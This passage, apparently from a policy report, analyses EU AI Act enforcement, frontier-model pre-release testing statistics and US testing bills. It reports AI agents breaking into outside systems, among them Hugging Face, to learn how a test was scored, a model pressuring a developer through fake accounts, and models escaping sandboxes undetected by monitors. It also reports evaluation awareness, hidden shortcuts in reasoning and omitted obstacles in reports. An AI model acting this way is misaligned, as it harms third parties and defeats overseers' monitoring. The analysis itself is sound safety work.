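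The report also has to include at least five random samples of what went into and came out of the model in each relevant test. That is very few. If a model misbehaved in 2% of runs, the chance that five samples would include an example is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096

or about 10%. A company that noticed the misbehaviour would have to include it anyway if it materially affected the assessment, and the AI Office can ask for more samples. But the five samples provide little protection against a problem that the company itself missed.

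The report is due by the day of release, but the AI Office can accept it up to 15 business days late if the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim version without delay. Claude Fable 5 was released on June 9, 2026, so its full report could have arrived as late as June 30. By then the US government had taken the model offline and later lifted its controls. The European procedure requires a company to test before release, but it doesn't give officials time to check the tests before the public gets the model.

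### Outside evaluators, and when a company can skip them

Signatories must also have qualified outsiders evaluate the model. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary of the Code's appendices, these evaluators should get access to the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Without that version, they would mostly be testing the filters.

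A company can skip outside evaluation if it can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. This exception made sense in a young profession, but it could become an easy excuse because the company decides how much to pay and how early to start looking. The company must at least justify its decision in the Model Report.

The other exception is for a model that is as safe as an earlier one. The new model must score no higher than the earlier model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk, and the company must not foresee it causing harm in a materially different way. A new flagship model would normally fail this test. If the earlier model was on the market before July 2025, it need not have gone through the Code's procedure, as long as the company knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

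After release, the Code requires companies to give some outside evaluators free access and not to retaliate against them for publishing what they find. A company can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. Such a rule gives researchers who find a bypass like Amazon's a way to disclose it other than a call with the White House.

The Code's security rules also have a gap. They don't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. Since Kimi K3.1 Pro has outscored Fable 5 on a general index, a company in Anthropic's position might argue that the Code no longer requires it to secure Fable 5. That argument looks weak if Fable 5 is still better at something dangerous, such as hacking, and Article 55 requires adequate security in any case.

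### Reporting an incident

The Act's phrase "without undue delay" is vague, so the Code sets deadlines that run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
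| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on July 20, so a report on that breach would have been due by July 25. That deadline is later than SB 1047 would have set but much earlier than the AI Kill Switch Act would set.

The Act's own definition of a serious incident lists deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. It doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, so a company that hasn't signed the Code could argue that stolen passwords and copied source code don't qualify.

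### Who has signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, complaining that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025). Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI aren't on the list either, so several leading publishers of open-weight models are outside the Code.

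Providers that have not signed the Code of Practice are still bound by Article 55 if they offer a model with systemic risk in the EU. They must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance" instead of relying on the Code. This gives them more freedom but less certainty, because nobody has established what would be adequate. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

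Signing the Code isn't a complete defence, because under its own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. If a company broke a commitment under the Code, the Commission would still have to show that the company had violated the Act.

### The stop button and the recall

The Act's "stop" button is separate from the Commission's power over general-purpose models. Article 14 requires the button, or a similar procedure, in AI systems for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, so that the person overseeing the system can halt it "in a safe state". A recruiter could use it to stop a screening tool that had begun rejecting everyone over 50, but the general-purpose model behind the tool would keep serving its other users.

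The Act does not yet require such a button. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

| | "Stop" button (Article 14) | Recall power (Article 93) |
|---|---|---|
| What it concerns | An AI system in a high-risk use | A general-purpose model |
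| Who uses it | The person overseeing the system | The Commission, through the developer |
| What stops | That system | Supply of the model in the EU |
| In force | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Since August 2, 2026 |

The European Commission's *Article 93*, as amended in July 2026, lets the Commission "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply. It can also request safeguards if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. The clause on recalls doesn't repeat that condition, so the Commission could perhaps request a recall without finishing an evaluation, although a court would want good evidence that the recall was necessary.

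Another part of the Article looks like a drafting slip. It lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover such things as documentation and copyright, but not Article 55, which covers safety testing. If a developer skipped its safety tests, the Commission could fine it or restrict the model, but couldn't use this clause to order compliance.

Before requesting a measure, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer and make any resulting promises legally binding. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page reproduces a recital that gives developers the procedural rights in an older EU product safety regulation. That regulation normally allows a company at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, except in urgent cases. In June, by contrast, the US government gave Anthropic about one day of telephone calls.

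### What a recall would stop

The Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall" only for AI systems. Withdrawing a system means keeping it from reaching new users, while recalling it means getting it back from existing users or disabling it for them. If a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can do both by closing access. If its weights have been published, a withdrawal could require the developer to take down its download page, but a recall would depend on other people deleting the copies they downloaded.

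The power also concerns the EU market. A developer could probably comply by blocking customers located in Europe and keep running the model everywhere else. That is easier than sorting customers by nationality, as the June order required. Closing the European service would not stop an agent from attacking European hospitals from a server in Texas.

Article 93 sets no deadline for stopping a model and no procedure for confirming that it has stopped. The Commission could check by demanding records or by trying to use the model, roughly as Simon Willison's script did to track Fable 5. A forgotten copy inside the company, like the one OpenAI found in July, would be harder to detect, and it isn't clear that a recall would cover it.

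### Documents, access and fines

An investigation is likely to begin with a request for information from the European Commission. Under Article 91, the request must state its legal basis, its purpose, what information the Commission wants and the deadline. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can require access through the developer's programming interface or by more intrusive means, including access to source code.

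The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the rules, giving misleading answers, refusing access or ignoring a requested measure. The maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure once turnover exceeds

€15 million / 0.03 = €500 million

For a company with an annual turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, or about 11 days' revenue. That is equal to 75 days of the top daily fine in the AI Kill Switch Act. The fine is a serious penalty for poor testing, but it is less effective for getting a model offline the same day, because the Commission would need a further decision to impose it and the company could challenge that decision in court.

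### Can the AI Office judge a frontier model?

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, including over 40 in its safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, gave these figures in answer to a parliamentary question that followed revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

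Forty specialists are enough to read Model Reports critically and investigate a few serious cases. But METR's researchers needed an AI model's help to read just the transcripts from the July incident, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast about 165 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, or about four per staff member if the safety unit doesn't grow. The Office couldn't repeat the developers' tests on that many models, so it would have to choose which ones to test.

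The European Commission's statement of August 2026 describes some help for the Office, a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts who can formally warn it about a model. The panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on October 9, according to the Commission. The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser and opened a secure channel for whistleblowers. That channel may be the most useful of these sources of help for internal models, which outside experts never see.

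The Office's lack of experience is a bigger concern than its size. Before August it relied on developers to grant access voluntarily, and it has not yet published an evaluation under its new powers. Nobody knows whether its staff could elicit a model's abilities as well as the developer can, or how they would handle an ambiguous result.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first cases concern the break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. According to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Virkkunen said in October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world.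 The requests covered outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't escape.

As of December 6, 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that it was preparing to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly in December or January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any EU-based organisations.

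### Does the Act apply to a test?

Both sets of incidents happened during testing, and Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* treats these as two separate grounds for exclusion. According to a recital, lawmakers wanted to respect the freedom of science, but the exclusion also covers research aimed at making a product.

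Most of the agents in the later part of the July attack ran on a research model not meant for release. If the Act doesn't apply to the model or the test, neither Article 55 nor the fine applies. Lawyers quoted in the October coverage take roughly this view, which is hard to rebut for the research model considered alone.

It is much weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the remaining agents. Article 2(8) covers only activity before a model reaches the market. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in the EU when the test ran, the exclusion no longer applied to it. OpenAI could reply that the version tested, which lacked the usual filters, was never on sale. But under Samwald and colleagues' Code, which OpenAI signed, versions with few or no safeguards count as part of the same model. The same timing question would arise for Anthropic's model.

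Another reply is that the Act plainly gives developers some duties before release. They must notify the Commission as soon as they know that a model will cross the compute threshold, and Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's "development". *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memorandum for the safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes these early duties for a covered model from the harder question of whether the Act covers models that never leave the company. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this reading, the Commission would be examining whether a company that sells frontier models had properly assessed the dangers of making them, rather than regulating the experiment itself.

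That reading fits the Act's purpose better than it fits the Act's wording. A judge could read "does not apply to any" testing literally and decide that the early duties matter only once a model goes on sale. OpenAI would then have had to account for the development risks of its commercial models but not those of the research model.

Pistillo's memorandum also argues that the Act covers some internal use. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for the developer's "own use in the Union", so the exclusion for testing may end when a company starts using a system for real work, even if the company never sells it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) partly supports this. It describes an exception for models that companies use in purely internal processes, but says that models with systemic risk don't qualify. The argument could become important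 for AI that does a laboratory's own research. It is weaker for the events of July, because OpenAI was still testing its agents. A company could also reply that it uses its internal models outside the EU.

The Act's exclusion doesn't extend to testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data. The agents did reach the real world, but an unplanned escape doesn't fit that definition very well.

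The Commission's strongest case is therefore probably about models already on sale, using the research model as evidence of how the company managed its risks. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point. Even if the companies are right, Article 2(8) requires them to follow other applicable EU law when they test, such as the rules on personal data. Those rules might punish a company whose agent copied Europeans' records, but they don't require it to isolate a hacking test or have someone watching who can stop it.

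## What pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra can show

How useful a legal duty to test is depends on what the tests can reveal. Tests of two models released in November 2026 provide fairly current evidence. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. As before, Mythos is the restricted version of the public model Fable, and organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for access, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

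### Who tested the models, and when

Each company tested its own model and published the results in a long report called a system card. Two outside bodies also ran tests before release: METR, which had investigated the July break-in, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI published its findings in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

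| Tester | What it tested | Access | When it tested | When it published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | An early version of Mythos 5.2, for its ability to do AI research | The programming interface, plus information from Anthropic | Observations dated September 23 | November 9, the day of release |
| AISI | A pre-release Mythos 5.2, for how well monitors could follow it | Safeguards off | Before release | December 2 |
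| AISI | A pre-release GPT-6.2 Astra, for hacking | Safeguards off | November 10 to 13 | December 1 |

METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.2 without pay, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. METR thought the model was a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers but probably could not fully automate AI research. Its observations were of an earlier snapshot of the model and were 47 days old at the model's release. METR refers readers to a later assessment of Anthropic that drew on much more internal information.

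For the previous version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access through the programming interface and could read the model's written reasoning. But it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR's work was closer to reviewing the company's evidence than to producing new evidence, though that may be the best use of two weeks.

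AISI had four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI released the model within days of the last run, and the results became public about two weeks after that. This timetable would satisfy most laws that require testing "before deployment", but it left little time to act on a bad result.

### The hardest simulated network

AISI's test used Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated company network for practising attacks). Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in each of its earlier ranges but planted none in Zero Energy, so a model had to find a way in that the designers had missed.

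| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

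Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence even though twelve is a small number. If the model's true success rate were 78%, it would win 12 times out of 12 only about 5% of the time:

0.78¹² ≈ 0.05

So a tester can be about 95% confident that GPT-6.2 Astra beats this network, under these conditions, at least 78% of the time.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three test conditions that favoured the model: AISI had switched off the safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Thesis9 concludes that the test doesn't show that a user of the public version could use it to break into a real company's network.

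That is correct, but the three conditions should be judged separately. AISI deliberately tested without safeguards, which was sensible because anyone who steals the weights gets the model without those safeguards. It also deliberately left out defenders, which limits the result more because an alert security team would have plenty of time to notice something during a 15-hour run. The head start was a mistake, and nobody can tell how much it mattered until AISI repeats the test without it.

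AISI nevertheless considers the results consistent with OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this rating means that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and new ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

### Why a failed test proves less

A single success shows that a model can do something, but a model may fail only because the testers elicited its abilities poorly. On Zero Energy, a shorter time limit alone could have reversed the result.

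If AISI had limited each run to five hours, GPT-6.2 Astra would have failed all 12 of its runs. With a 24-hour limit, GPT-6 Astra would have failed at least 6 of its 11, because its median run took 42.6 hours. Both results would have looked reassuring, but they would have reflected the time limits more than the models' ability. An attacker with a few hundred dollars can keep a model running for two days.

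GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy, yet some of the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face ran on it. Both can be true because most of the agents ran on a research model and the agents shared what they found. A tester who runs one copy of a model at a time learns little about what it can do in a large group of agents.

Sometimes the tasks are too easy. When Mythos 5 came out in June, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but the tasks couldn't provide one. METR wrote that it would need more hard tasks. Zero Energy now has the same problem. The next model will presumably beat it too, and a test that every new model passes can't show how much better each one is. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unbeaten "for a lot longer".

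Twelve runs at the median price cost about $2,000, while the network took five months to build. A government that wants good ability tests must therefore pay mostly for people to design them. It also shouldn't write a particular test into law, because the test could be useless before the law takes effect. The EU's vaguer requirement to use "state-of-the-art" methods is better in this respect.

### Measuring help with biology

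A hacking test has a clear result, because the model either takes over the network or doesn't. The risk a model poses in biology is harder to measure, because testers avoid any test that would produce a pathogen.

Anthropic instead asked people to work on difficult scientific problems with Mythos 5.2. One scenario concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another concerned rare-earth elements. According to system card results quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), 13 of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario thought they couldn't have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5.

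These figures suggest that the model saved a lot of time, but they are opinions, and people are not very good at judging what they could have done without a tool they have just used. A comparison group working without the model would be better evidence. The work also had serious weaknesses. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model kept citing only loosely relevant research and overrating small variations on existing work.

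Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its next threshold for biological weapons. Mowshowitz agrees but asks what number would have reached it. Without a number set in advance, the company looks at slightly worse results each time and decides they are still acceptable. He doubts that this method will catch the model that finally makes a real difference. A testing law could help, with little added burden, by making companies commit to a passing mark before they see the results, much as the EU's Code of Practice calls for them to define risk levels.

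### How often does Mythos 5.2 leave its sandbox?

Anthropic also tested how often Mythos 5.2 would use credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox. It did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

The rate for Mythos 5 was alarming, and a fall by a factor of more than 12 within five months is real progress if the test measures what it seems to. Anthropic had made leaving the sandbox easy, so the 3.1% rate doesn't predict what would happen in ordinary use. It is still high for a company that runs many agents. At that rate, about 310 of every 10,000 agents in a similar situation would reach outside the sandbox.

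In a different test, AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. When it did try to escape the weakest sandbox, 45% of its attempts succeeded without raising an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

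If the refusal rate was about the same in the weakest sandbox as overall, the share of all runs there that ended in an undetected escape was roughly

0.36 × 0.45 ≈ 0.16

The same model's sandbox escape rate can be reported as 3.1%, 16% or 45%. Anthropic's figure mainly measures the model's willingness to leave when nobody has asked it to, while AISI's 45% measures its ability once it has agreed to try. A law that capped a model's "escape rate" would have to specify the instructions, the sandbox, the monitor and whether refusals count, or companies would report the lowest figure.

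OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most behaviour tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests it more often failed to mention something that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. These omissions matter because people who use agents, and many testers, rely on the agents' own accounts of what they did.

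### How much 10,000 clean tests prove

Suppose a developer runs a behaviour test *n* times and the model never misbehaves. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that the record leaves plausible, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one for which that chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

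p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The earlier examples of 300 failed attempts at a dangerous task and 1,000 obedient shutdowns both follow it. It looks much less reassuring when a popular model handles, say, 100 million requests a day:

| Clean tests | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
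| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

The third column gives an upper limit, and the true number may be zero. But 10,000 tests without a failure can't distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails 30,000 times a day. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take 300 million tests without a failure. If each test cost as much as a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, the total would be about $50 billion.

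Even this ceiling assumes the tests are independent, and they often aren't. A developer might write 100 scenarios and run each 100 times. If the model's behaviour depends almost entirely on the scenario, the developer has about 100 independent results instead of 10,000, and the ceiling rises from 0.03% to 3%. The July agents also influenced each other, and testing each one alone would not have measured that.

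Anthropic's search for its own incidents gives some real numbers. As Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts, the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organizations' systems. If each incident was one transcript, that is a rate of about 1 in 47,000. Someone who checked a random 10,000 of those transcripts would have found nothing about 81% of the time:

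(1 − 1/47,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.81

The first scan had also missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts of all kinds and found no other incidents as serious. Four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million, a rate some 2,500 times lower than 1 in 47,000. Both rates are correct, but the lower one doesn't mean the model is safer, because most of the added transcripts were less likely to produce a break-in.

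### Making a test realistic without making it dangerous

The rule of three applies to real use only if the tests resemble real use, and making a hacking test realistic can be dangerous. In the spring and summer of 2026, AISI routinely gave models internet access in these tests because real attackers have it. In one test, Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organizations. In one case, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to pressure a developer into approving harmful code.

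Nine out of 43 is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. Even the low end of that range would mean something was badly wrong. The finding about Mythos 5 was valuable, but AISI shouldn't have made it in a way that harmed a stranger.

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after reporting the incident in August. It resumed most of its work by October 1, after restricting internet access and starting to monitor tests as they ran, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The tests are now safer for the public but less like a real attack. If a model performs better with open internet access, a test with restricted access will underestimate its abilities.

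### Models that suspect they are being tested

A sealed environment may also lead a model to recognize or suspect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In 96% of cases in AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends.

Anthropic tried to measure how often a model acted on the possibility that it was being tested, rather than just considering it, by examining the model's internal computations during automated behaviour tests. A judge model scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that awareness of the test had shaped a real choice. According to the results quoted in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more, compared with 36%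 for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

The main complaint in cheema's post is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour. This is a fair criticism, because without an estimate a reader doesn't know how far to discount the 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 may leave its sandbox less often than Mythos 5 because Anthropic trained it better, or because it more often notices that the sandbox is a test. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which of these explains why models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better.

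A pessimistic calculation shows how much could be at stake. Suppose a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, suspects one in 96% of tests, and never suspects one in real use. Then only 4% of its tests are informative. Out of 10,000 clean tests, that leaves 400, and the ceiling becomes

3/400 = 0.75%

or 750,000 failures in 100 million uses, 25 times as many as before. These assumptions are probably too harsh. A model that suspects tests this readily may suspect them in real work too, and would then behave well there for the same reason. Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should act, asks for consistent behaviour either way.

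Awareness of a test can also make a model behave worse. OpenAI's agents in July knew they were in a test, and they broke into Hugging Face largely to find out how the test was scored. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to real systems. A model that is usually right to assume it is in a simulation could do real harm when it is wrong. Training a model to behave the same way in simulated and real situations therefore seems more promising than building tests it can't recognize.

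OpenAI faces the same difficulty. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026) quotes the company as finding more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had cautioned that observing no failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that test awareness may be more common than the company believes and that dangerous tendencies could change suddenly as models grow.

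### Written reasoning as evidence

Testers check a model's written reasoning for test awareness and many other things. The reasoning is useful only if it reflects what the model is doing, and training can accidentally make it less accurate.

Google (2026) described such an accident in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In one training run, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also applied, by mistake, to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who judged the model by its reasoning would have concluded that it had become much more honest, although to a large extent it had just stopped mentioning its shortcuts.

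Google uses the accident to explain why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. The accident also matters for testing laws, because a tester who receives only the finished model can't easily tell whether something like this happened during training. The developer would have to notice it and then disclose it. Requiring developers to keep and share records of how training treated the model's reasoning would add very little work, and outside testers could use those records to judge how far to trust the reasoning text.

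A model may also need to write down less of its reasoning. AISI measured how hard a maths problem models could solve without writing out any steps. GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models. The more a model can work out this way, the less a reader can learn from its text about how it reached a decision. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the team expected.

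AISI still considers monitors useful, but its results suggest that testers should check a model's actions against independent records where they can, and treat clean-looking reasoning as one piece of evidence among several.

### What changes after release

A pre-release test covers a model with particular tools and instructions, but that setup changes almost as soon as customers start using the model. They connect it to their email, databases and other agents, while the developer changes the standard instructions, adjusts the filters and adds features. The weights may stay the same, so these changes would not necessarily trigger a duty to test a "new" model.

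These changes can have large effects, as OpenAI found when it added ChatGPT's standard instructions and software to its hacking test after the July break-in. In November it reported that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce GPT-6.2 Astra's failures to mention obstacles. Both findings are encouraging, but they may not apply to a customer who uses the model without those additions.

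Access to a model can also change. Anthropic recently expanded the programmes through which organizations can apply for Mythos, so more people can now use the version with fewer safeguards. This may be justified, since defenders also need its hacking abilities. But the risk from a model that can hack depends partly on how many people have it, and no test of the model can measure that number.

Retesting after every change would be impractical, because large services change constantly. A sensible law would require new tests after major changes, such as giving the model internet access, letting it run for much longer or removing a filter. For other changes, the developer needs to monitor the model in use. Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts shows that this is feasible on a large scale. The first stage searched for signs such as web addresses, and Claude then examined the 9.2 million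 transcripts it selected. But when scans are done late, incidents can go unnoticed for months. One of the four incidents happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August.

### Why testing is still worth requiring

Most of these problems affect the attempt to prove that a model is safe. Tests are much better at finding out that it is dangerous, and they can often do so cheaply. A failure as common as Mythos 5's in the weakened sandbox is hard to miss. If a model leaves its sandbox in 39% of scenarios, the chance that ten independent scenarios all come out clean is

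0.61¹⁰ ≈ 0.007

or less than 1%. Rare failures will get through, but a developer that runs no tests will miss the common ones too.

People outside the company can also use ability tests to decide what to prepare for. After the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their defences. OpenAI strengthened its own protections when GPT-6 Astra reached the "Critical" level. Neither step required proof that a model was safe, and both would have been harder to justify on a general suspicion alone that models were getting better at hacking.

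Comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute numbers. Anthropic's 3.1% may be a poor estimate of how Mythos 5.2 behaves for customers, but if the same test had returned 39% again, that would have been reason enough to object to the release, even though the test is imperfect. Test awareness makes this comparison less certain too, but testers can partly correct for it by running the same scenarios with and without obvious signs of a test. A law could require developers to report both results.

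The best argument for a legal duty to test may be that a company under commercial pressure will otherwise drop tests that are slow, expensive or embarrassing. Anthropic and OpenAI currently publish many unflattering findings, including the 39% and the unmentioned obstacles, but mostly by choice. A competitor that tested less would have fewer bad results to report in its system card. The state laws passed since the veto differ on who should check the developers' tests.

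## Bills in Congress that would let the government block a release

Three proposals in Congress would require American developers to test frontier models before releasing them and would let the government block the release of a model that tested badly. In December 2026, no federal law required such testing, and no agency had a power designed to block such a release.

### Federal testing today

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models for the government. It started under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, which signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to their major new models before and after release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in 2025. Congress has never written it into law, and Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*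 points out that it has no funding unless Congress approves some. A draft House bill from June 2026 proposed $300 million for it.

The voluntary previews of up to 30 days under the executive order of June 2, 2026 focus on hacking and other national-security risks, according to HSF Kramer. The order also calls for benchmarks to identify which models need review, but by late June the government had published neither procedures nor standards. In August the White House asked companies to review a new safety framework, SiliconANGLE reported in *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026).

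If a preview reveals something alarming, officials can ask the developer to wait, but the order gives them no power to stop the release. HSF Kramer cites reports that the administration asked OpenAI in June to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a small group of approved organizations. A developer has good reason to agree to such a request, since the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic that same month.

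The administration has since obtained promises about auditing. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a four-point commitment. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as self-regulation. The deadlines came in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by January 31, 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Amazon, which publishes the best American open-weight model, did not sign.

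### A 2025 bill that would have started with research

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require federal testing of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Department of Energy, whose laboratories already do classified work on nuclear weapons, would run the testing programme. It would include red-teaming and evaluations by third parties, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The security company ObjectSecurity puts the penalty for violations at a minimum of $1 million a day.

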